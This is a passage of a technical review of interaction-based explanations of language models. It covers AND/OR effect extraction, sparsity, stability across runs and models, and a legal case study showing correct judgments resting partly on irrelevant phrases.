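This model meets all the conditions of both theorems. The order limit holds with M = 2, the average score rises steadily, gradual decline holds with p = 2, and the rise in the scaled average changes by only 0.02 per word. Yet an analyst who treated each salient interaction as a learned phrase would report 45 two-word phrases. Zhang and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, and suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other black-box systems. For the same reason, the proof can't be used to tell a system that has learned phrases from one whose score merely rises smoothly with the amount of text.

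The example also shows how easily a high R² can arise. Pairs account for 90 of the 100 points in the word-counting model's AND list, but the best description without pairs, using one value per word, still has an R² of 0.96. AND effects measure changes from the fully masked input, while R² is an average over all masked inputs. Most of those inputs keep about half the words, and the curve is nearly straight in that range.

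An R² of 0.997 for 100 effects is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well simpler models fit the same scores. With ten variables, a model with one effect for each word and each pair of words has 55 effects plus a constant, and requires no search for important groups. If its R² were 0.99, larger groups would add very little to the fit, and "sparse" would mean little more than "low-order". If its R² were only 0.8, the extracted effects would capture something that a standard low-order model misses.

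In their main text and methods, Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a low-order model of similar size, with random functions or with untrained networks. Ren and colleagues compare their counts with the theoretical bound, but they calculate that bound from the same network, so it isn't a control. The closest test to a low-order comparison is the Berkeley group's on short film reviews, where SPEX fitted the scores clearly better than any method that gives each word a single value. Combinations therefore matter in those reviews, but the test doesn't show how much of the gap adding only pairs would close.

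Li and Zhang come closest to a negative control when they describe extreme cases in which a network either collapses into a simple linear model or fails to learn patterns that recur and help to classify inputs. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it has at most one effect per word. It would therefore have the shortest list of effects, so sparsity doesn't distinguish a network that combines words from one that never does.

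An untrained network would be an especially useful control, because it has the same architecture and masked inputs but has learned nothing. In an image network that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, early training weakened medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened low-order ones. This suggests that training contributes to sparsity, at least in that network, although the training curves show relative strengths, not the number of salient interactions. Running the comparison on a language model would mean giving it random weights, keeping the same ten words and threshold, and then computing the R² of an equal number of effects.

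### When an added word lowers the score

Monotonicity is a condition on averages, so it doesn't require every word to raise the score. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some words are irrelevant or count against the target. If nine words each add 1 and a tenth subtracts 3, the average score still rises by 0.6 with each added word.

Negation is different because it reverses the contributions of other words. In a review with nine positive words, each worth 1, and a "not" that makes all of them negative, the average score with k words kept is 1.1k − 0.2k². It rises to 1.5 with three words and then falls to −9 for the full text, because more of the masked inputs contain "not" as k grows. The condition also fails if the target is "negative" instead of "positive", since the average then falls before it rises.

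This model still has only 18 AND effects, one for each positive word and one for each pair of a positive word and "not". So a prompt can violate monotonicity and still have a short list of interactions. In the three language models, sentences that violated monotonicity also had few salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80 of a possible 1,023, though this was 1.5 to just over 2 times as many as the other sentences had.

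Ren and colleagues attribute the violations to incomplete training, which they say is hard to avoid because language is so diverse. That may explain some cases, but even a perfectly trained model should change its prediction when "not" is added to its input. Corrections, exceptions and misleading details can have the same effect, so a theorem that excludes them doesn't cover sentences whose logic a reader would particularly want to understand.

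Zhang and colleagues' choice to explain the token that the model predicts also makes monotonicity more likely, because the token that scores highest on the intact prompt will usually score lower when words are missing. A study that explains the correct answer even when the model gets it wrong would probably find more violations, because additional words may lead the model away from that answer.

Some functions do have a long AND list. Besides OR patterns, Ren and colleagues mention random noise, periodic functions, and tasks that depend on whether a number is odd or even. If the score is 1 when the number of kept words is odd and −1 when it is even, every group of k words has an effect of absolute size 2^k. Ten words then give 1,024 effects, including the constant. They regard this as an unusual task with no real patterns to find.

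### A projection of the network

The odd-even function has a simple description in Fourier terms, with a single non-zero coefficient, although it has 1,024 AND effects. A pure AND of ten words has one AND effect but 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients. Whether a list is short therefore depends on both the network and the kind of patterns the analyst allows. Short texts seem to be fairly sparse in both descriptions, so sparsity alone can't show that AND and OR patterns are the ones a network uses.

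Zhang and colleagues accept part of this point. Early in the paper, they propose treating AND and OR interactions as the primitive inference patterns a network encodes, but in the discussion they write that their work "simply projects the oracle inference patterns" of a network onto the space of interactions, where "oracle" means whatever patterns the network really has.

A projection in this sense describes the network's behaviour in a chosen vocabulary. On the masked versions of one prompt, the full list of effects reproduces the network's output exactly, and the 100 largest reproduce it very closely. This doesn't mean that the network calculates those effects one by one. In the word-counting model, for example, the 55 effects exactly describe the results of a calculation that uses no word pairs. The same list also may not predict the network's response to a paraphrase or to a word that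 was never in the prompt.

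## Whether the same interactions are found again

If a list of interactions describes something real about a model, extracting it again should give much the same list. Many of the interactions should also appear in other models that do the same task well, and on similar inputs. Universal matching guarantees none of this, so recurrence is better evidence than a perfect match with the scores. But lists can agree by chance or because the extraction method favours agreement, and most of the published percentages don't include an estimate of either effect.

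### Two runs on one model

Chen and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same BERT models, using film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset for classifying sentiment. The two runs used the same scores and differed only in the starting values of γ, the numbers that divide each score between AND and OR. From each run they took the 100 largest AND effects and the 100 largest OR effects, then counted how many groups of words appeared in the lists from both runs.

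| Model | Overlap of AND lists | Overlap of OR lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

The "only 21% overlap" that the paper reports is the best of the four results. Two lists of 100 groups, drawn at random from the 1,023 that ten words can form, would overlap by 9.8% on average, so the two AND lists for BERT-base are hardly more alike than random lists.

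The penalty is convex, so the differences must come from ties or unfinished runs, not from the local minima that Chen and colleagues blame. Near-ties also matter in an unfinished run, because two very different lists can have almost the same penalty. A linear-programming solver can verify that it has reached the minimum, so using one would show how much of the disagreement comes from unfinished runs.

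The length of the lists also lowers the overlap. A typical input has tens of salient interactions, so most of the 200 interactions listed for each run have effects close to zero, and their ranking is nearly arbitrary. Comparing only the salient interactions would be more informative, but the overlap might still be low, since the paper also shows a sentence for which even the five largest interactions in BERT-large differ between runs.

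### Why large groups are the least stable

Suppose that every score contains an independent error with variance s². The AND effect of k words adds or subtracts 2^k scores. The variances of independent errors add up, and subtracting a score contributes as much variance as adding it. The error in the effect therefore has a variance of

2^k · s²

and a standard deviation of 2^(k/2) · s. The same holds for OR effects, which also combine 2^k scores.

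If a score's typical error is s, the effect of a pair of words has a variance of 4s², so its typical error is 2s. For eight words, the variance is 256s² and the typical error is 16s. If the scores are typically off by 0.1, the pair's effect is typically off by 0.2 and the eight-word effect by 1.6. On the log-odds scale, 1.6 is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 83%, so an analyst could easily mistake small irregularities in the scores for an important eight-word pattern.

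The error represents small peculiarities in how the model responds to individual masked prompts. It isn't random, because a model computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. Prompts that differ by one word probably have similar peculiarities, and an error common to all the scores cancels out of every effect. Treating the errors as independent therefore probably overstates how much they change the effects.

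Li and Zhang also found that interactions in images were much less stable when they involved more patches. They applied adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to mislead a network, to pictures of the digit three. On their measure of sensitivity, interactions of one patch scored 0.81, pairs 0.94 and groups of six 14.89. The result doesn't confirm the formula, because these perturbations are not independent errors.

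The formula may also explain why the two BERT runs agreed so little. Chen and colleagues drew the starting values of γ at random with a standard deviation of 1. These values enter the effects in the same way as errors do, so the AND effect of all ten words starts with a random component of about 32. The optimisation has to remove this randomness, and if it stops early, remnants that differ from run to run are left, mostly in large groups. Starting every γ at zero would make the runs identical but would hide the problem, because the list could still be an arbitrary choice among equally good ones.

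### Extracting from several models together

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to look for interactions that several models share. They run all the models on the same masked inputs and solve for all the splits at once:

1. **Penalise the largest effect per group.** For each group, the method finds the model with the largest absolute effect and adds only that effect to the penalty. If one model has an effect of 3 for "not" and "good", the others can have any effect between −3 and 3 for that pair at no extra cost. AND and OR effects count separately.
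2. **Add a smaller penalty on every effect.** With the first penalty alone, a model could fill its list with redundant interactions wherever another model already has a larger effect. The method therefore adds α times the sum of all absolute effects in all models, with α between 0 and 1.
3. **Share most of the split.** Each γ is the sum of a part common to all the models and a part specific to one. The specific part can't exceed half the average difference between the intact and fully masked scores.
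4. **Learn an error term.** This is the same 2% error allowance as in extraction from a single model.

The limit in the third step still allows a typical score to go to AND in one model and to OR in another, because moving a score from an even split entirely to the AND side changes γ by half the score. The common part makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments compared BERT-base with BERT-large on film reviews, and LLaMA with OPT-1.3B on passages from SQuAD. In both pairs, joint extraction found more shared interactions than separate extraction, but its lists were slightly longer. For one review, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions under joint extraction and 16 under separate extraction. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from the 2,048 possible effects would share only one or two.

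The gain was larger for the BERT models than for LLaMA and OPT, which already had more in common. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to discard wrong interactions during training. They also compared LLaMA with Aquila-7B and again found more similarity than between the two BERT models. Two pairs of larger models are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks also differ, since the BERT models classify a whole review while the larger models predict the next word of a passage.

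### How much of the agreement is built in

Joint extraction rewards agreement, so finding more of it is partly a check that the optimisation works. The imaginary networks A and C show how far this can go. Network A responds only to the whole idiom "green hand", while network C responds fully to either word. Separately, each needs one interaction with an effect of 6.8, and the two have nothing in common. But longer lists also reproduce their scores:

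| Interaction | Network A, short list | Network C, short list | Network A, long list | Network C, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| "hand" | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| "green" AND "hand" | 6.8 | 0 | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| "green" OR "hand" | 0 | 6.8 | −3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

If the penalty counts only the largest effect in each group, it is 13.6 for the two short lists together and also 13.6 for the two long ones. With the long lists, all four interactions appear in both networks. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't require the effects to have the same sign, so they would count all four as shared, even though one network needs both words and the other needs only one.

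Any α above zero rules out the long lists in this example. With real models, the amount of agreement depends partly on α, which the analyst chooses to balance the two penalties. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 with the BERT models, the agreement fell while the sparsity hardly changed. They take this as proof that the penalty on the largest effects works.

Some of this influence is harmless. When several equally short lists fit a model's scores, choosing the one that resembles another model's list makes the two easier to compare. But the explanation of BERT-base could then change if the analyst replaced BERT-large with another model, even though BERT-base stayed the same. An analyst could measure how much agreement joint extraction itself produces by applying it to a trained model and a copy with random weights. Any agreement beyond chance between those two would have little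 to do with a shared understanding of language.

The result for the single review is reassuring, because 16 of the 25 shared interactions would probably have turned up without the joint penalty. Chen and colleagues' claim that shared interactions are more faithful is less clear, because faithfulness concerns one model at a time. An auditor would particularly want to find errors peculiar to one model, and two models trained on similar texts can share an error.

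### A comparison of sixteen language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026) extracts interactions from each model separately, without the joint penalty. For each model, it minimises the sum of absolute effects, with an error allowance of 1%. The agreement it finds between models therefore can't come from a penalty that favours matching lists.

The study covers sixteen open models. Six are from the Qwen family, from Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B, and three are generations of LLaMA. The others are Falcon-7B, GLM-Z1-9B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The prompts are 20 sentence beginnings from a collection of finance datasets and 20 from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The input variables are ten randomly chosen words with clear meanings in each prompt. To save computation, the study compares selected pairs of models rather than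 every pair.

The study compares the two models in a pair on the same target token. To choose it, the study ranks all the tokens by their scores in each model, adds the two ranks, and picks the token with the lowest sum. An interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models and has the same kind (AND or OR) and sign in both. This definition is stricter than the earlier one and would reject the AND and OR interactions in the long lists for networks A and C.

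For each prediction, the models had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 that were not shared. At most, then, just over a quarter of a model's interactions were shared (22 of 80). The shared ones had larger effects on average, involved fewer words, and were mostly positive. The paper concludes that the shared interactions are the models' reliable patterns and that the others behave like noise.

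### What chance would give

The paper doesn't estimate the overlap expected by chance, but it can be roughly calculated. Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions. If each of two models had 80 salient interactions picked at random from these, they would share about three, and one or two of those would have the same sign. A count of 2 is therefore no better than chance, but 22 is far above it.

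This comparison overstates how far the models' agreement exceeds chance, because salient interactions are not spread evenly over all group sizes. Ten words form only 55 groups of one or two words, which give 110 AND and OR interactions. If half of each model's 80 interactions came from these 110, two otherwise random lists would share about 15 interactions, about 8 of them with the same sign. Most of the matches would be single words and pairs, because there are so few to choose from. This can explain some of the tendency for shared interactions to have a low order, as can the greater sensitivity of large groups to noise.

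The comparison can also understate how much two models agree. A single word's AND and OR effects are interchangeable, so two models might agree about a word but fail to match because the extraction assigned its effect to AND in one model and to OR in the other.

A fairer control would shuffle the words in one model's list, for example by exchanging "rules" with "airspace" throughout, and count the matches again. This keeps the number of interactions, their sizes and their signs, and removes only the connection to particular words. The average count over many shuffles would show how much two such lists overlap by chance.

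Li and Zhang do report a chance baseline in their 2023 study, which compares networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional objects. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%, while the networks' interactions overlapped by 50% to 95%. For two VGG-13 networks trained from different starting weights to recognise the digit three, the overlap depended on how strong an interaction had to be in the first network:

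| Minimum effect in the first network, as a share of its largest | Also salient in the second network |
|---|---|
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 30% | 95% |

The second network's threshold stayed at 5%, so a strong interaction in the first network needed only a modest effect in the second to count as found again. The random sets also do not account for group size. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain by chance alone, and the increase with strength is what one would expect if the large effects were real and many of the small ones were noise. The same may not hold for language models, since these networks solved a simple task almost perfectly.

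### Effects that cancel out

To measure how much the positive and negative effects offset each other, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses the uncancelled-effect ratio:

ρ = |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects

The ratio ρ is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. Unlike the cancellation factor η in the sparsity theorems, ρ combines all group sizes before taking the absolute value. In the comparison of language models, ρ was higher for shared interactions than for the others. The paper interprets strong cancellation as a sign of noise.

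The different numbers of interactions account for part of this result. If ten effects of equal size have random signs, the average ratio is about 0.25. With seventy, it is just under 0.1, because the signs balance out more evenly in a large set. A small set of shared interactions would therefore cancel less than a large set of non-shared ones even if the signs were random.

Effects that cancel each other can also be meaningful. The AND effects of "not very good" have a ratio of only 0.13, mainly because the negative effect of "not" with "good" reverses the positive effect of "good". An analyst who discarded strongly cancelling effects as noise would miss this reversal.

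### Whether better models agree more

The paper's main claim is that more advanced models resemble each other more. It measures this with κ, which compares the sum of the shared effects with the sum of the others:

κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of non-shared effects|)

The study averages κ over the prompts and over the two models in a pair. For the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3-8B and the DeepSeek distillation, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46% on the finance texts. It was lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. The WikiText results followed the same pattern.

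*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* describes these values as more than two thirds of the prediction score, although the lower end of the range is below that. The description is also misleading because κ is calculated from sums, in which positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3 and the non-shared effects are 10 and −9. Then κ is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, but the shared interactions account for only 3 of the 22 units of absolute effect. A high κ means the shared interactions dominate the net result for the intact prompt, but it is little indication of how many patterns two models share.

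The choice of target may also raise κ for the better models. If two models both give a token a high probability, the effects in each must add up to a high score, which favours large positive effects in both. The predictions of two weaker models may differ more, so the token with the lowest combined rank may not have a high probability in either. Some of the difference in κ could then come from similar predictions rather than from similarity in how the input words support them. Comparing only prompts on which all the models give the target a similar probability would help to separate these two explanations.

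BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are awkward examples of weaker models because predicting the next token from the beginning of a sentence is an unusual task for them. They were trained to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are better comparisons, and Qwen2.5-1.5B also had lower values on WikiText.

Shared ancestry doesn't explain all of the similarity, since κ was also high between Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and GLM models. Overlap in public training text might explain more of it. By its own account, the study is preliminary and includes no larger models or closed frontier models. Its results, from 20 prompts per dataset, support the view that several mid-sized models depend on some of the same word groups, but they aren't enough to show that language models in general are converging on one set of patterns.

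Zhang and colleagues report similar results for two other pairs of models. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a LLaMA-based DeepSeek distillation, and Phi-4 with a Qwen-based one, choosing targets to which both models gave the highest probability. The proportion of shared effects was largest for single words and pairs of words. For groups of eight to ten words, there were too few salient interactions to draw firm conclusions. An interaction again counts as shared only if it has the same sign in both models. The paper cites earlier work for how to extract shared interactions, and doesn't make clear whether they were extracted from the two models separately or jointly.

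### From one input to the next

Interactions may also recur across inputs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a network that detects glasses in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They divided 50 faces with glasses into nine parts, such as the left eye, the nose and the hair, and extracted the interactions for each face. They then made a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were salient in the most faces. On average, it contained 83.0% of a face's salient interactions. For 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, a dictionary of the same size contained 68.7%.

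Nine parts form 511 groups, so there are only 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions. Choosing 100 of them at random would cover 9.8% of a face's salient interactions on average. The dictionary would cover more than that even on random data, because it consists of the interactions that occurred most often in the same faces. If each face had 50 salient interactions chosen at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 22% of them, and if each face had 20, about 30%. The reported figures are well above both.

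Group size matters here too. Nine parts form only 45 groups of one or two parts. With an AND and an OR interaction for each, that makes 90 interactions, which all fit in a dictionary of 100. If a network had no salient interactions among three or more parts, the dictionary would cover every list completely, even if the lists differed from face to face. The 83.0% would be more convincing alongside the coverage of a dictionary made up of these 90 interactions and ten others. Building the dictionary from half of the faces and testing it on the rest would also remove the advantage of choosing and testing on the same data.

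In an earlier version of the test, Li and Zhang found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones in several kinds of networks. As a control, they trained networks to identify a location from the strength of wireless signals, and gave a growing share of the training examples random labels. A dictionary of a given size covered less as the share of random labels grew, and adding noise to the signals also lowered the coverage. The AND formula matches the scores of all these networks equally well, so the decline shows that recurrence depends on what a network has learned. It doesn't show exactly what changed, because a network that memorises random labels may also have longer lists or larger groups, and either would lower the coverage.

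Li and Zhang also checked whether an interaction pushes the score in the same direction on different inputs of one category. For each interaction, they calculated the share of its salient occurrences that had the more common sign, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to frequent interactions. The result was usually above 80%. If the signs were random, the average would still be above 50%, because an interaction that occurs once always scores 100% and one that occurs three times scores 75% on average. But frequent interactions with random signs would score close to 50% on average, so a high score for them is good evidence of a consistent role.

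Neither dictionary test uses text. Every face has a left eye and a nose, but the fifth word of one sentence has no natural counterpart in another. To test a language model this way, an analyst would have to put the same phrase in many sentences and check whether its interaction appears each time. A large effect for "green" and "hand" in a prompt about painting doesn't show that the model treats the two words as a unit in a prompt about carpentry.

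## Which word combinations language models use

Each interaction has a group of words, a target token, a sign and a size, though an interaction found in one prompt may not recur in the next. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* gives three examples from the beginnings of sentences in financial texts and Wikipedia.

| Words | Kind | Target token | Effect | Multiplies the target's odds by | Changes a probability of 10% to |
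|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strong", "spatial" | AND | "variation" | +0.87 | 2.4 | 21% |
| "fly", "airspace" | OR | "rules" | −0.53 | 0.59 | 6% |
| "virtually", "virginia" | AND | "min" | +0.19 | 1.2 | 12% |

The scores are log odds, so an effect of size I multiplies the odds by e^I. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. An effect of 0.87 raises a probability of 10% to 21%, but it raises 1% only to 2.4% and 99% only to 99.6%.

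### Idioms

The words of an idiom should have a large joint AND effect on the idiomatic meaning but little effect on it separately. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* uses the prompt "I am a green hand means that I am a", with "beginner" as the target, but reports no measured effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the same idiom, and the paper by Chen and colleagues uses "raining cats and dogs", but neither reports a measured effect, so the best-known examples are not evidence about any model.

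Even a large measured effect would need a control, such as a prompt about someone who has just painted a fence, in which "green" and "hand" both have their literal meanings. If the pair still raised the score of "beginner", the model would be responding to the two words appearing together, whether or not they form the idiom.

### Negation and double negation

A simple negation should produce a negative AND effect between "not" and the positive word it reverses, as in the invented "not very good" example. Double negation is harder to recognise. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, and "impress" contributes 2 points. "Never" and "fails" each reverse the sign of that contribution, and have no effect without "impress". In "never fails to impress", the two reversals cancel out and the score is 2 again. The AND effects are:

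- "impress": +2
- "never", "impress": −4
- "fails", "impress": −4
- all three words: +8

The three-word effect is four times the contribution of the whole phrase because it offsets two effects of −4. An analyst who saw only the +8 would overestimate how positive the phrase is, and one who saw only a −4 would think the model had wrongly scored it as negative. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is specific enough to look for in a real model.

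### Intensifiers and familiar phrases

An intensifier such as "very" should have little effect alone, and its AND effect with the word it strengthens should have the same sign as that word's own effect. "Strong" and "spatial" are the easiest of the three examples to explain, but "strong" isn't an intensifier here because it doesn't strengthen "spatial". If the two words are next to each other in the sentence, both describe the noun that follows, as in "strong spatial variation". Fewer nouns can follow both adjectives than can follow either one alone, so a positive AND effect on "variation" makes sense.

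The pair might also just make the model assign a higher probability to scientific vocabulary in general. To check this, an analyst could calculate the pair's effect on other target words, such as "correlation" and "resolution". A similar effect on all of them would suggest that the model was responding to the type of text rather than to a particular phrase.

### Interchangeable evidence

When either of two words is enough, they should have a joint OR effect and little effect of their own. *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), a study of legal language models by Zhang's group and others, includes a case in which Andy and Bob "fight chaotically" and Andy "threw a punch". The two phrases have an OR effect of +0.39 on the charge "assault" in one model, and +0.12 on "intentional injury" in another. Both phrases describe violence, so either could plausibly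 provide this part of the score. "Threw a punch" also has effects of its own, 0.79 and 0.34, so the phrases are only partly interchangeable.

The OR effect of −0.53 for "fly" and "airspace" is harder to interpret. It seems to mean that either word makes "rules" less likely, perhaps because the model expects a different word in a text about aviation. But it doesn't show that "airspace" lowers the score overall. Suppose that "airspace" also has an effect of +1 by itself and "fly" has none. Two lists then describe the same scores:

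| Interaction | List with OR | List with AND |
|---|---|---|
| "fly" | 0 | −0.53 |
| "airspace" | +1 | +0.47 |
| the pair | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 1.53 | 1.53 |

In both lists, "fly" alone lowers the score by 0.53, and "airspace" raises it by 0.47 with or without "fly". Both lists have the same extraction penalty, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer either one. The two words seem to be substitutes that count against "rules" in the first list, but seem to support it together in the second. The pair's effect is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst also reports the effects of the single words.

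### Groups with no evident meaning

"Virtually" and "Virginia" have little in common except their first three letters, and "min" is probably the beginning of a longer word, such as "mining" or "minority". The effect of 0.19 is not evidence that the model links them through a meaning, such as virtually all the mines in Virginia. It is also small enough to come from irregularities of about 0.1 in the scores.

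Chen and colleagues illustrate shared interactions with a sentence in which two networks both have AND interactions for {black, dog} and {black, dog, over}, and OR interactions for {black, dog} and {black, over}. "Black dog" is an ordinary description, but there is no obvious sense in which "black" could replace "over". The pair {black, dog} has both an AND and an OR interaction. If those two effects were equal, together they could represent a separate effect of each word.

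### Reading a sign and a size

The punch example also shows why a single effect doesn't measure a phrase's importance. In the English-language model, "threw a punch" has an effect of 0.79 alone, an AND effect of 0.17 with "fall into a coma", and an OR effect of 0.39 with "fight chaotically". Masking "threw a punch" in the full text removes the first two effects, but "fight chaotically" still triggers the OR effect. The total from these three interactions therefore falls by 0.96, from 1.35 to 0.39.

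A negative effect may only correct for double counting. With AND effects alone, the OR effect of 0.39 would become 0.39 for "fighting", 0.39 for "punching" and −0.39 for the pair. The −0.39 wouldn't mean that the two words together make "assault" less likely.

Every effect also depends on four choices:

- **Target token.** A word that lowers the score of "rules" may do so by making "restrictions" more likely. The legal study explains whole charges by adding the log odds of their tokens, so its effects convert directly into odds only if the charge is a single token.
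- **Baseline.** The legal study learns the baseline that makes the interactions sparsest, so a short list is less surprising.
- **Chosen variables.** Merging "chased" and "with an axe" into one phrase would change their effects.
- **Fixed context.** The effect of "with a shovel" includes whatever the model does with the words that are never masked, such as the defendant's name and the question about the charge.

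### The legal case study

*Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* examined whether a model that gives the right judgment does so for acceptable reasons. It tested SaulLM-7B-Instruct, trained on English legal texts, and BAI-Law-13B, fine-tuned on Chinese ones. Both are small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The cases came from CAIL2018, a collection of 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, and the researchers translated them into English for SaulLM-7B-Instruct. They shortened each case, asked the model for the specific charge against one person, and chose ten informative words or phrases as input variables. They analysed only cases the models judged correctly.

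The researchers divided the phrases into three groups. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the judgment, such as "threw a punch". Irrelevant phrases include times, places and emotions, such as "anger". Forbidden phrases are important facts that shouldn't affect the defendant's charge, usually because they describe what someone else did.

An AND effect counts as reliable if its group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect is split equally among its phrases, and only the portions assigned to relevant phrases count as reliable. An AND effect of "threw a punch" and "anger" would be entirely reliable, while an OR effect of the same two phrases would be half reliable. The final measure is the reliable fraction of the total absolute size of all salient effects.

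| Case | Reliable share, SaulLM-7B | Reliable share, BAI-Law-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Andy punches Bob after a quarrel | 71.5% | 61.2% |
| Andy injures Charlie, then Bob kills him | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Two men rob Andy, whose occupation varies | 81.4–84.0% | 78.9–87.1% |

In nine other cases, the shares ranged from about 30% to 87%. The study concludes that a correct judgment can hide a lot of wrong reasoning.

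### A correct answer for the wrong reasons

The second case in the table shows how this might happen. Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and slightly injures him. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. When asked what crime Andy committed, both models correctly answer assault. But in SaulLM, the phrase "with a shovel", which describes Bob's attack, has an AND effect of +0.93 on Andy's charge. In BAI-Law, "death" has an effect of −0.43. The study argues that the models react to violent phrases without matching each action to the person responsible. Such a model could give the right charge because Bob's attack also looks like an assault.

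However, a single phrase's AND effect is measured with all the other chosen phrases masked. A reader who knew only that someone had used a shovel in an incident involving Andy could reasonably guess assault, but might correctly ignore the shovel after seeing the whole story. The +0.93 therefore doesn't prove that the model confuses Andy with Bob when it reads the full case.

Removing "death" and "with a shovel" is a better test, because the description of Andy's own actions remains. The study reports that this significantly affected the model's confidence in Andy's charge, but doesn't give the size of the change. Another useful test would be to change Bob's crime to theft and see whether Andy's charge changes.

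The negative effect of "death" is also ambiguous. A death makes a murder charge more likely and an assault charge less likely, so the effect may show that Bob's crime influences the model's judgment of Andy. But the same shift would be sensible when much of the text is masked. According to the study, negative interactions may support other judgments, and interactions it classifies as reliable aren't always correct.

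### How much the labels decide

In a later version of the study, retitled *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, sixteen legal experts labeled the phrases by majority vote. Three of them had worked as criminal trial judges for more than eight years. The experts agreed on most phrases, but three of the sixteen considered Bob's "hit" relevant to Andy's charge, while the rest considered it forbidden.

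In the punch case, "causing" counted as irrelevant in the original study, but all sixteen experts called it relevant. The reliable share rose from 71.5% to 76.9% for SaulLM and from 61.2% to 77.0% for BAI-Law, which eliminated the original difference of about ten percentage points between the models. The new label is probably the reason, because the effects for BAI-Law are identical in both versions. A comparison between two models isn't very informative if it depends on how one classifies "causing".

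The number of phrases with each label also affects the share. The experts labeled four phrases in the punch case relevant and six irrelevant. An AND interaction between two randomly chosen phrases would count as reliable 67% of the time, and one between three phrases 83% of the time. The shovel case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, so these figures fall to 31% and 17%. Much of the difference between the cases could therefore arise even if the models' effects had nothing to do with the law.

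The share also leaves out the many small effects. For SaulLM in the case of the punch, the 50 largest effects have an average absolute size of 0.078, or 3.9 in total. The almost 2,000 other effects average only 0.005 but add up to about 10. Most of them presumably cancel out, but so do many of the large ones. The later version measures cancellation in four models on five legal datasets, and finds more than 60% in all but one of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset it tests. Because the reliable share is based on absolute sizes, an unreliable share of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the final score has the wrong basis.

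### When the answer changes

The robbery case provides more direct evidence, because the error is clear from SaulLM's answers without interpreting any interactions. With the other facts unchanged, SaulLM's answer was "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer.

The study attributes the change partly to an interaction among three parts of the input: the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings". The interaction's effect fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. A difference of 0.16 could change the answer only if the two answers' scores were already close. Replacing "Wednesday" with "Thursday" would show whether the model is biased about occupations or changes its answer easily in general.

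The error doesn't show in the reliable share either. The share was 81.4% for the judge, where SaulLM answered correctly, and 84.0% for the volunteer, where it answered incorrectly. For the volunteer, the study explained the score of "robbery" rather than the model's answer. A model can therefore have mostly acceptable reasons for the right charge and still choose another answer. Since the study otherwise selects cases the model judged correctly, it can't show whether a low reliable share predicts mistakes.

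### Selected examples and stronger tests

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses 40 prompts. At 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, that would give 2,000 to 6,000 interactions for one model, so three examples are weak evidence of what is typical. Some pairs will also look meaningful by chance, because the input variables are content words from the same sentence. These words usually share a topic, so a reader can connect almost any two of them. For example, "fly" and "airspace" would look like a sensible pair even if their measured effect were noise.

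Blind ratings would be a fairer test. People would see real groups of words mixed with random groups of the same size from the same sentence, and judge which ones belong together. If they chose the real groups no more often than the random ones, the apparent meaning would come mainly from the readers. The sixteen experts in the legal study classified individual phrases by their relevance to the law, but they didn't judge whether the extracted combinations made sense.

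The legal study also added irrelevant words, such as emotions and occupations, to some cases. This is a partial test, because the researchers knew that the words shouldn't matter but not how much they affected the model. They therefore couldn't check whether the extracted effects were accurate. To check this, they could train a model to raise a target's score by 3 only when two unrelated words, such as "ladder" and "violet", both appear. The extraction should then return an AND effect close to 3 for that pair, and no large effects for similar pairs that the training didn't link to the target.

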